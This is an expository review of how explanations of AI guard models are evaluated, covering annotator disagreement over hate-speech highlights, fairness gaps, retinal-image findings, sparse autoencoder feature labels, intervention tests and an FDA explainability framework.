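Annotators of hate speech often disagree about both the labels and which words to highlight. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's α of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights in HateXplain, a collection of annotated posts from Twitter and Gab. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The intersection over union between annotators' highlights was only 0.35, so many human highlights would miss the usual pass mark of 0.5 if scored against another annotator's.

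Agreement was higher in a Portuguese collection of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, at 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for highlights. That collection used two experts and two labels, offensive or not, whereas HateXplain used crowd workers and three labels, so the difference doesn't show that experts agree more than crowd workers about the same material.

In one HateXplain post, the writer insults people who support immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and the third called it offensive. All three marked words such as "immigration" and "islamic", but only the third marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". Majority voting discards those three words along with the third annotator's label. The word "idiot" may be why that annotator judged the post to be a personal insult rather than an attack on a group. Highlighting it is evidence for a different label, so it makes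 little sense to count it as a mistaken explanation of the majority's label.

Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate a model's highlights on 40 posts. For a post with an explicit slur, four people rated the highlight's plausibility 4 out of 5 and one rated it 3. For a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, the ratings were 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The joke's hostility depends on what it implies, so readers had less reason to agree on particular words.

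### Graded highlights and model rankings

Muscato and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on different versions of the human highlights in HateXplain. One method, called masking in the table, trains the model to fill in hidden parts of the highlights and then to label posts. The other trains it to label posts while pushing its attention towards the highlighted words. AUPRC scores the model's ranking of words without a fixed cut-off, here using the graded highlight as the reference.

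| Method and training highlights | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.479 |
| Masking, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.421 |
| Masking, graded | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.370 |
| Attention, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 |
| Attention, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 |
| Attention, random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.380 |
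| Attention, graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 |

The models' rankings change with the measure. Among the masking models, the one trained on majority highlights ranks last by IOU F1 and first by AUPRC. Across all the models tested on HateXplain, the correlation between IOU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01, so a model's score on one measure is almost no help in predicting its score on the other. The grading of the reference only partly explains this, because AUPRC also removes the cut-off.

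The model trained on randomly sampled words has the highest IOU F1 in the table. If those words were sampled from whole posts rather than from the words annotators had marked, this result is a reason to distrust IOU F1.

The evidence is more mixed than Muscato and colleagues' conclusion that both kinds of measure favour graded and union highlights suggests. The graded models were also trained on the spread of the labels instead of the majority label, so the highlights may not explain the whole difference. The table includes the better of two graded versions for each method, and the other attention version had an IOU F1 of only 0.372. On the Portuguese comments, where annotators agreed more, the attention model trained on majority highlights scored best on all three plausibility measures.

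Training on human highlights had much less effect on fidelity, as measured by comprehensiveness, than on agreement with those highlights, as measured by token F1. The graded attention model has a much higher token F1 than attention from the ordinary BERT classifier in the original HateXplain experiments (0.681 against 0.497), but a slightly lower comprehensiveness (0.406 against 0.447). The comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the training method. Muscato and colleagues train a single attention head in one layer to match the human highlights, then read the explanation from that same head. BERT's other 143 heads can still use the same words as before.

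In the Portuguese results, by contrast, the attention model trained on majority highlights scored highest on both comprehensiveness and plausibility, so the two do not always diverge. A developer who trains a guard on human highlights needs to measure both.

### Whose highlights models match

An average over annotators can also hide a pattern in who disagrees. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked 744 people to judge the sentiment of reviews or answer common-sense questions, and to mark the words that supported their answer. The annotators belonged to six groups, which combined two age ranges with three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and white). The researchers compared the marked words only for texts on which all six groups had chosen the same answer (between 152 and 209 in each of three datasets), so any remaining differences were in the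 evidence the groups chose.

The groups marked different words. Young Black annotators' highlights matched the other groups' least on the sentiment tasks, and white annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's. The team also computed explanations for 16 models, all small by current standards. On sentiment, the explanations generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for young white annotators on one dataset. There were no large differences between groups on the common-sense questions.

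A model that agreed with a group's answers did not necessarily match that group's highlights, so a developer who checked only whether a guard was equally accurate for every group would miss these differences. Larger models did not have smaller gaps.

The gaps were modest, with the best-matched and worst-matched groups differing by 0.054 on average, compared with the models' average token F1 of 0.29. Part of this gap could be chance, because the highest of six averages will exceed the lowest even if the groups do not really differ. Each group had only one annotator per text, so it is hard to separate group habits from individual ones. The ethnic categories were not clear-cut, since many people recruited as Latino described themselves as white, and Jakobsen and colleagues replaced these people. The study is good evidence that the choice of annotators can affect a plausibility score, but it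 does not show which groups would disagree about threats or dangerous instructions.

### Gaps between the groups that posts target

Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, study a different kind of group, the people a hateful post is about. They calculate the average AUPRC of explanations for posts about each of eight groups, such as women, refugees and Jewish people, then subtract the lowest average from the highest. With integrated gradients, this gap was 0.08 for BERT, 0.06 for the related model RoBERTa and 0.03 for a version of RoBERTa with rationale regularization.

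The remedy adds to ordinary training by also teaching the model to predict which words people marked and to make its internal representation of a post less useful to a second network that tries to guess the targeted group. Talukdar and colleagues tested the two additions separately and together. Predicting human highlights raised the AUPRC from 0.55 to 0.58 but reduced the gap only from 0.058 to 0.052. Making the group harder to guess reduced the gap to 0.036 and raised the AUPRC to 0.56. With both additions, the AUPRC was 0.59 and the gap was 0.030.

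The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. BERT's scores for the best and worst groups, 0.58 and 0.47, differ by 0.11, but the paper states a gap of 0.08. The paper also gives two accuracies for the RoBERTa classifier without additions, 0.692 and 0.748. Refugees, the lowest-scoring group for BERT, appear in relatively few posts, so their average score is uncertain.

The gap is also affected by a weakness of AUPRC, which tends to be higher when the reference highlights are longer. If people mark more words in posts about women, explanations of those posts will score higher without being any better. Subtracting the score of a random ranking for each group would correct for this, but the gap's definition doesn't include that step.

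Hiding the targeted group could also remove legitimate evidence, because hate-speech policies usually depend on whom a post attacks. Talukdar and colleagues acknowledge that strong pressure to hide the group can suppress information the task needs. In their tests, classification got slightly worse only at the strongest setting.

A smaller gap would not show that the explanations make sense to the people whom the posts target. HateXplain's annotators did not have to belong to the group that a post targeted. If they miss an insult that members of that group would recognise, a model that always misses it too can still match their highlights equally well for every group.

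### Signals that experts do not know

Experts can agree and still lack the relevant knowledge. If a guard relies on a real sign of harm that they have never noticed, a faithful highlight of that sign will look implausible to all of them. The usual response to an explanation with high fidelity and low plausibility is to repair the guard, which in this case would stop it from using a valid sign of harm.

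The best-known example comes from medicine. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017) describes models trained on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. One model predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97, meaning that, given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. Eye doctors knew of no way to do this, so they would have had to reject any explanation of the model's predictions if they had judged it by whether it matched their knowledge.

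It would also have been reasonable to reject the result at first, because the model might have learned something about the cameras or the clinics. The original team had tested the model on two separate sets of patients, but Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) trained a new model and tested it at a different hospital with a different camera. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the loss came from eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, where accuracy was 69.4%. In the other eyes it was 85.4%, close to the original figure. A model that relied on a quirk of the original camera would probably have done worse on those eyes,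 so this was good evidence of a real signal, though it did not identify the signal.

### From a heat map to a tested feature

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, looked for the signal by using explanations as a source of ideas. They trained their own model, studied its saliency maps and generated images that it rated as strongly male or female. From these they listed 14 possible differences, such as a larger optic disc or more blood vessel branches in men's eyes. They measured all 14 in 100 new photographs, found that 9 differed significantly, and then measured those 9 in another 400.

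Five differences held up in the second set of photographs. Men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. Optic disc size did not hold up, although it was one of the clearest differences in the first 100 photographs.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes. The ophthalmologists picked the man's eye from a pair 51.6% of the time before the training, no better than guessing, and 65.9% of the time afterwards. Thirty-one people with no experience of retinal photographs improved by the same amount, so the experts' experience had given them no advantage. An explanation that every expert would have called implausible in 2017 could be partly plausible to the same people after a short lesson.

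The saliency maps came from Guided GradCAM, which had failed the randomisation test in 2018. This did little harm because the team used the maps only to suggest hypotheses, and the measurements did not depend on them. But the measurements don't show that the model used these five features, because a feature can differ between men and women without influencing the model. Testing this would require changing each feature and checking whether the prediction changes.

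The new photographs also came from a hospital that had supplied some of the model's training images. Testing on them guards against chance findings, but not against findings that are specific to that hospital's patients or cameras.

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) write in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that the specific features behind the predictions "remain elusive". A formula using 42 measured features, including colours and the angles of blood vessels, reaches 80.4%, compared with up to 97% for deep-learning models. The figures come from different populations, but the difference is large. An explanation can therefore name real features and still leave out much of what a model uses.

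### Real signals and accidental ones

The eye studies had to determine whether the model uses each suspected cue and whether that cue is linked to the condition for a reason that will last. Changing the cue shows whether the model uses it. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to alter one visible attribute of a medical image at a time, and observed the classifier's prediction as the attribute changed. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each attribute might mean.

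One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Paler blood vessels made this prediction more likely, as doctors would expect, but so did thicker eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the panel suspected that the classifier had learned to use make-up as a sign of age and sex.

New data alone might not expose this cue. If women at another hospital also wear more eyeliner than men, the link between eyeliner and low haemoglobin will appear there too. A better test would compare women of the same age with and without eyeliner. If their haemoglobin is the same, eyeliner provides no information beyond age and sex. Photographing one woman before and after she removes her make-up would be more direct, because her haemoglobin stays the same and any change in the prediction is an error.

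In Yamashita and colleagues' data, one such link disappears when men and women are analysed separately. They scored each eye from 0 for the most masculine appearance to 1 for the most feminine. Smokers' eyes looked more masculine on average, scoring 0.39 against 0.57 for non-smokers, but 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women. Among men, smokers averaged 0.34 and non-smokers 0.36. Among women, the averages were 0.65 and 0.64. Neither difference was significant.

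Researchers can also remove suspected accidental cues before training. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, a later study, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) selected men and women with diabetic eye disease who were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Their model could still tell the sexes apart, with an AUC of up to 0.75, so differences in those four characteristics are unlikely to explain the result. Matching can't rule out a cue that nobody thought to match, and the features behind this model's predictions are again unknown.

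Some cues remain unresolved. Lang and colleagues found that more visible blood vessels beneath the retina made their classifier more likely to predict that a patient was male, the opposite of what earlier research suggested. The panel thought the dataset might be responsible, perhaps because of differences in short-sightedness between its men and women, and called for further study. The panel could also see some attributes changing but could not describe them. A plausibility score of zero would not have fairly summarised what the experts knew in either case.

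### New kinds of harm

The same reasoning applies when a guard flags a kind of harm that no expert has studied. Imagine a service that edits recorded voices. Its guard starts flagging some requests as possible fraud, and the explanations highlight the words "more tired". Fraud specialists see nothing suspicious in those words. They may be a real sign of fraud, because criminals who imitate a relative's voice want it to sound exhausted, or the guard may have learned a coincidental correlation.

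The developer can check whether the guard uses the phrase by replacing it with "more cheerful" and changing nothing else in the request. To learn whether the phrase is a sign of fraud, she needs independently confirmed cases. Suppose it appears in 40 of 200 confirmed frauds and 10 of 1,000 ordinary requests, which makes it 20 times as common in fraud. But 100 of the frauds and only 25 of the ordinary requests were requests to edit a voice, and the phrase appears only in such requests. Among voice edits, it occurs in 40 of 100 frauds and 10 of 25 ordinary requests, or 40% of both, so once she knows that a request is a voice edit, the phrase gives her no further evidence of fraud.

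If the rates had differed within voice edits, she would repeat the comparison with cases from another company or a later period. The phrase might come from a template that one group of criminals used for a month, which would make it a real but short-lived signal.

Because the eye researchers had a reliable record of each patient's sex, they could check predictions based on a signal that experts couldn't see. Safety researchers have a harder task, since the labels for a new kind of harm may themselves be people's guesses. If reviewers looked for fraud only among the cases the guard had flagged, the phrase would seem to predict fraud because the guard had selected the cases. Labels from another guard model have the same weakness if the two models learned from similar data. For the gravest harms, such as help with a biological weapon, nobody can wait for enough confirmed cases to run the comparison.

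### Judging without an agreed reference

Evaluators can judge highlights against a written policy instead of asking annotators what seems harmful. Suppose the policy forbids threats of violence against the person addressed. The evidence in "I will kill you tonight" must then include the violent act, "kill", and its target, "you". The guard's highlight of "kill" and "tonight" omits the target, and the third annotator's "you" omits the act, so both are incomplete. Annotators who had interpreted "evidence of harm" differently now have the same task.

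A policy defines what the organisation counts as harmful, which may differ from what is harmful. A policy that ranked threats by urgency would make "tonight" essential, and the message gives no evidence about which policy is better. Reviewers can also read the same rule differently, so the developer still has to measure how well they agree. The policy may have no rule for a new harm, and reviewers who apply it strictly will then reject a true signal, as the eye doctors would have done.

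Another option is to report plausibility separately for each group of annotators, as Jakobsen and colleagues did. The report should include the number of people in each group and how closely its members agree. If highlights overlap by 0.40 within groups and 0.39 between them, the grouping explains very little of the disagreement. If the figures are 0.60 and 0.30, a single average would hide a real difference between the groups.

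Separate scores for each group can show that the groups disagree, but not whose judgment should prevail. The people targeted by a coded insult probably understand it better than others, so their highlights deserve more weight. That argument is weaker when everyone understands the words but disagrees about how offensive they are. The choice of groups also matters, because dividing people by age and ethnicity will miss a disagreement between, say, programmers and everyone else.

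Where no standard exists, the developer can record that instead of a score. Suppose 80 of 100 highlights have a reference and an average score of 0.70, while the other 20 concern a new kind of harm. Scoring those 20 as zero would lower the average to 0.56 and count missing knowledge as error. Leaving them out without comment would make the guard seem better understood than it is. The developer should report 0.70 for the 80 highlights and list the other 20 as unjudged, noting what evidence would be needed to judge them. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest recording unexpected cues in a model card, a document that describes a model's intended use and known weaknesses.

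A developer could misuse this option by calling any embarrassing highlight unjudgeable. She can reduce the temptation by deciding which kinds of harm lack a reference before she sees the explanations. Even with the record, someone must still decide whether to block the 20 flagged users' requests without knowing whether the guard has detected something real.

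## Explanations based on internal features

A highlight on "more tired" shows the developer which words triggered her guard, but not what the guard computed from them. To learn more, she can search the guard's hidden states for features, meaning directions that correspond to some property of the text. An explanation of a flag might then be "The feature labelled 'violent threat' was active."

An explanation based on an internal feature claims that the feature's label describes what activates it and that the feature affected the decision. For example, a feature labeled "threats" might respond only to threats but have no influence on the decision, or it might control the decision but respond to something quite different.

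### How an autoencoder finds features

Google's small model Gemma-2-2B has a hidden state of 2,304 numbers at each position in a text. Many researchers suspect that models represent far more properties than the hidden state has numbers, by giving each property its own direction and using only a few directions at a time. If so, a single number contributes to many properties and means little by itself.

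A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions. For a hidden state x, it computes activations z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and adds up the corresponding directions:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … (plus a constant)

In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where the squared distance penalises a poor reconstruction and λ sets the cost of using features. Suppose x is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild x exactly from 1.2 of (1, 0) and 1.6 of (0, 1), with a total activation of 2.8. It can also use (0.6, 0.8) alone, with an activation of 2.0, and the penalty favours this cheaper solution. The model may really use that direction, but the arithmetic does not prove it.

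In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial hidden states, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four autoencoder designs each reproduced 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the true directions and the best found 43%. The directions they found were almost all among the most common. This is discouraging for safety work, because signs of serious harm may be rare in the training text.

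### How a language model writes the label

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description of the feature. A separate copy of the model then read the description and guessed which of 100 texts activated the feature. Half did, and the rest were random texts that did not. The label score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

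A label can get a high score and still be wrong about the programmer's message. Suppose a feature responds to "kill" in any sense, and 45 of the 50 activating texts are threats while 5 are about computing. If none of the 50 random texts contains a threat, guesses based on the label "violent threat" would be right for 45 of the activating texts and all 50 random ones. The label would score 0.95 even though the guesses were wrong for every computing text. A developer could expose this error by also testing the label on harmless prompts like those in XSTest.

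Labels also tend to describe a feature's strongest activations better than its weaker ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores when the test used only random text fragments than when it included the top examples, although the features still outperformed the baselines. If the Python question activates the feature only weakly, the label may not apply to that question. *ConceptGuard* (2025), which extracts features related to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), found that some features had several meanings, which made it hard to attribute decisions precisely or write clear safety rules.

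### A flag built from features

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, turned features into a working guard. They recorded the features of an existing guard model, Qwen3Guard, on safe and unsafe conversations, and scored each feature by how well it separated the two:

s = (mean activation on unsafe texts − mean on safe texts) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

The new guard uses only the best features, typically 32. It multiplies each feature's activation at the current token by s, adds up the results and stops the chatbot's reply if the sum exceeds a threshold.

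Suppose a feature labelled "violent threat" averages 3.0 on unsafe texts and 1.0 on safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.5. Its s is (3.0 − 1.0)/(1.5 + 0.5) = 1.0. If its activation at "kill" is 2.4 and the other features add 0.6, the total score is 3.0, which exceeds a threshold of 2.5, so the text is flagged. The feature contributed 80% of the score. Without it, the score would be 0.6 and the text would not be flagged.

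For this kind of guard, the list of contributions explains the score exactly, though the labels may still be wrong. It does not explain how Qwen3Guard reaches its verdicts, which differ from the new guard's. On three sets of prompts, the new guard's F1 score averaged 90.8 out of 100, compared with 84.4 for Qwen3Guard. Fang and colleagues also chose the features by correlation and did not test what happens inside Qwen3Guard when a feature changes. An ordinary guard processes its features through further layers, so its developer has to run that test.

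### Strengthening and weakening a feature

If the explanation is faithful, weakening the "violent threat" feature should lower the guard's violence score, and strengthening it should raise the score. To remove the feature, the developer runs the message through the guard up to the layer where the autoencoder works, sets the feature's activation to zero, rebuilds the hidden state and runs the remaining layers. The reconstruction is imperfect, so she also needs a run with the state rebuilt but no feature changed. Suppose the Python question scores 0.90 normally, 0.84 after reconstruction alone and 0.35 with the feature removed. The drop from 0.90 to 0.84 comes from the reconstruction, so the feature's effect is 0.84 − 0.35 = 0.49.

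She should also strengthen the feature in a message that the guard allows, such as the question about stopping a hung process. A large enough push in almost any direction may change the verdict, so she needs to compare the result with those of equally large pushes along other features. A null result is also hard to interpret, because several features may carry the same information, just as "murdering" served as a backup for "kill" in the message about the battery.

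Some features respond reliably to a topic but have little effect on what the model does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how closely its activations match the words associated with it, and an output score, for how closely its effect on the generated text matches those words. Features with high output scores were much better for steering the model, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. Even when a feature has a good label, its effect on the model therefore still has to be tested by intervening on it.

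A successful intervention does not prove that the autoencoder found the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues copied feature values from "Tokyo" to try to make Gemma place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. On a score that combines both goals, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

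The comparison is less damaging than it seems. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so a direction of length 1 could still have a learned component of up to 0.6. Autoencoders with completely random, fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62. The procedure also learned which features to copy, so it tested groups of features and provides little evidence about any single labelled one.

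### Shapley values for 116 features

Changing every feature separately takes many runs, so researchers would like attributions that predict the effects of these changes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (October 2026) tested Shapley values for this purpose in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features and short film-review sentences. They trained a linear classifier to predict each sentence's sentiment from the features, and used Shapley values to divide the classifier's score among the features. They then selected 116 features that the classifier used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. They strengthened each one inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

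The rank correlation between the size of a feature's attribution and the size of its effect was 0.256. In a random pair of features, the one with the larger attribution would have the larger effect about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation with the direction of the effect was −0.054, so the sign of an attribution did not help predict which word the feature would favour. A developer who weakened a feature because its attribution pointed towards "unsafe" would be about as likely to see the score rise as fall.

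The result for direction probably comes more from averaging than from Shapley values. For a linear classifier, a feature's average Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and its mean activation in the 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference should be near zero and its sign mostly due to chance. For example, with a weight of 0.5, a test mean of 0.30 and a background mean of 0.32, the average Shapley value is −0.01, but another background sample with a mean of 0.28 would make it +0.01. The classifier's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

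An average over many sentences also doesn't explain a single decision, so Xie and Al-Moubayed computed Shapley values for single sentences as well, removing features instead of strengthening them. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation was 0.20 with the size of the effect and 0.14 with its direction. The correlation with direction is better than nothing, but still too weak to rely on for a single flag.

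Another reason to expect weak correlations is that the Shapley values explain the added classifier, whereas the effects occur in GPT-2. In the linear case, the values are exact for the classifier, but GPT-2 may use the same features differently. A developer who trains a small classifier on her guard's features and explains that classifier has the same problem.

This also limits what agreement between methods can show. With a nonlinear classifier, Shapley values and two gradient-based methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but predicted the effects in GPT-2 poorly. Schuster and Boge treat agreement between methods as grounds for trust, but these methods may have agreed because they were all explaining the same classifier.

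Attributions were especially poor at finding what was missing from a sentence. They ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not about 79% of the time when Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause such as "it was wonderful", but 52% of the time, close to chance, when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. A decision to allow a message may also depend on something being missing. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that many of the features it selected were less active in a jailbreak than in the original harmful request. An explanation that lists only active features would leave these out. The paper's method deliberately avoids choosing features by their labels, and the paper reports that single features are hard to interpret as explanations of behaviour.

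### What changes a label's score

The same feature's label can score very differently depending on how researchers run the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, from July 2026, measures this for two models and four kinds of score. Simulation tests whether the label predicts how strongly the feature responds, and detection tests whether it predicts which texts activate the feature. Fuzzing tests whether marked words in a text fit the label, and purity measures whether strong activations are limited to the labelled idea.

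The study uses the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance between features is 0.01 and the variance of each feature's scores across test runs is 0.03, the result is 0.25. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* treats values below 0.5 as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the scores show almost no stable differences between features. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M, a small research model.

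| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The choice of texts matters most, both between collections and between examples from the same collection. Rewording the label matters least, except for fuzzing, which was unreliable throughout. Results for an 8-billion-parameter model were similar. On every score except fuzzing, the ten best features under one random choice of examples overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as expected by chance. A developer who watches only the features with the best labels might therefore watch a different set after repeating the test.

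A label's score can change even when the label barely does. For one feature, five random choices of examples produced nearly identical labels, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Their detection scores were all 0.65.

The simulation figures may exaggerate the effect of choosing examples at random. The average simulation score over more than 200 features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five choices, much more than random choice alone should produce, so something else may have differed between the runs. Average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, so the low value of 0.18 for detection is easier to trust, though it may partly reflect how little the features differed.

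A score that changes with the collection of texts can still be correct, because a feature may have a clear meaning in one subject but not in another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) described a related problem, in which a neuron that seemed to represent one simple idea in one dataset could seem to represent a different idea in another. A developer should therefore label her guard's features using messages like those the guard receives, since a feature that seems to mean "violent threat" in news stories may seem to mean "ending something" in programming questions.

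The features can change too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting weights. In one comparison using Llama 3 8B and about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared. An auditor who trained her own autoencoder on an unchanged guard model might therefore find no counterpart to the developer's "violent threat" feature. Even with a fixed autoencoder, a harmless rewording could activate different features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* cites work by Li, Srinivas and colleagues that found features sensitive to small changes in the input.

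### Tidy labels from random networks

Label scores come closer to measuring plausibility than fidelity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites earlier findings that the scores closely match people's judgments of how interpretable a neuron is. The scores can also distinguish between some models with the same prediction error. A model designed to use few neurons at a time scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model. But a neuron can be easy to describe even if the model did not learn to use it.

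In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first released in 2025, Heap and colleagues tested whether scores for automatically generated feature labels differ between trained and random networks. Like the original randomisation test for saliency maps, their experiment replaced learned weights with random ones. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained new autoencoders on the randomised versions and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. The label scores for trained and random networks were very similar in the largest model but differed more in the smallest models.

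The study mainly used the fuzzing score, which is a weakness because that score later proved unreliable, but detection gave similar results. The test could also show a difference, since label scores fell to about chance in a control that kept the trained weights but represented each word by new random numbers every time it occurred.

The control suggests that the hidden states of an ordinary random network retain information about which word came in, because "kill" still enters as the same list of numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds only to "kill", and a language model can label it accurately, even though the network has learned nothing about violence.

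In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributes the paper's similar scores to single-word features, which are the easiest to label, and adds that Anthropic had already tried random weights in 2023. Anthropic's team found many single-word features, along with others that it could not interpret sensibly. Another commenter blames the evaluation method for the result and bets that features from random networks are much worse.

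Heap and colleagues' own data support the replies. The study used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. A feature that responds only to "kill" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to "kill", "stab", "shoot" and "strangle" has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, where one would expect more abstract features, but tended to stay lower in random networks. A feature is better evidence of something learned if it responds to many different words and still has an accurate label. High entropy alone is not enough, because the control with fresh random numbers also had high entropy, but its features were nearly impossible to label.

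Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. The average label score was 0.88 when the autoencoder's directions had to stay near their random starting points, and 0.90 after full training. In another test, they gave random, fixed values to the part that decides which texts activate each feature, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Label scores can therefore reveal a badly damaged autoencoder, but a high average does not show how much of the labelled structure the model learned.

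Selecting features by their labels can also hide a guard's faults. *SAFER* (2025) studies a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. *SAFER* picks out features that differ between preferred and rejected replies, has GPT-4o rate each one's relevance to safety, and keeps only those with the top rating of 5. This is a reasonable way to find features that people would associate with safety, but it would probably exclude a feature labelled "tired voices", even if that feature caused every flag on the requests to make a voice sound "more tired".

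## Combining the three results into a verdict

Keeping only the features that look relevant to safety amounts to testing plausibility first and discarding any that fail. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration recommend a similar order in their framework for medical devices. The order can determine whether anyone notices a faulty model.

### Four criteria for medical devices

Lago and colleagues released the framework in 2025 and published a journal version in January 2026. It concerns AI that reads medical images, and it represents their views, not FDA policy. They want every explanation method to come with a two-part scorecard. The first part describes the method, its known failures, its intended users and their task. The second reports results on the three tests and on usefulness, which is whether an explanation helps a clinician work more accurately or faster.

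The table lists their main measures and the change that each would need for a guard model.

| Criterion | Medical images | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (stability) | Similarity of heat maps after noise, rotation or a lower radiation dose | Rewordings that leave the guard's decision unchanged |
| Plausibility | Overlap with the lesion or a region that radiologists marked | Reference highlights, reported with the annotators' disagreements |
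| Fidelity | Randomised weights, deleted features, or a transparent model whose reasoning is known | Natural replacement words, compared with random highlights |
| Usefulness | Clinicians' performance with and without the explanation | Moderators' or developers' performance with and without it |

Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on a detector of breast lesions, using 150 computer-generated mammograms. Half contained a lesion whose exact position they knew. They compared two kinds of heat map. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network to see which ones affect the prediction, while Eigen CAM shows the main patterns in the network's activity.

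The heat maps changed noticeably when the researchers lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the images, although the detector's accuracy remained stable. Ablation CAM's maps overlapped with the lesions much more than Eigen CAM's did. They also did better on fidelity, because the detector's accuracy fell when the researchers masked the region Ablation CAM marked most strongly, but largely held when they masked Eigen CAM's region.

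Part of the fidelity test is less convincing. In two example images, masking the top region left the detector's prediction unchanged, yet Lago and colleagues count the example whose heat map changed a lot as higher in fidelity. Neither prediction depended on the masked region, and a large change in the map shows only that the explanation responds to the input. By the same reasoning, if someone deleted "kill" and the highlight moved to "Python", the explanation would count as higher in fidelity even if the guard's score stayed at 0.90.

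### Plausibility as a filter

Lago and colleagues test consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity. They place plausibility early because an implausible explanation "may lack meaningful insight", however well it matches the model. Only methods that pass all three tests go on to a study with clinicians, which saves the experts' time.

Lago and colleagues also give an example that counts against this order. A classifier uses patient information in the background of the image to tell sick patients from healthy ones, and the heat map highlights that information. The map has low plausibility but high fidelity. If plausibility acts as a filter, the developer discards the map before measuring its fidelity and may never learn that the classifier is faulty. Lago and colleagues conclude that plausibility and fidelity need independent evaluation, which is a better rule than the order they propose.

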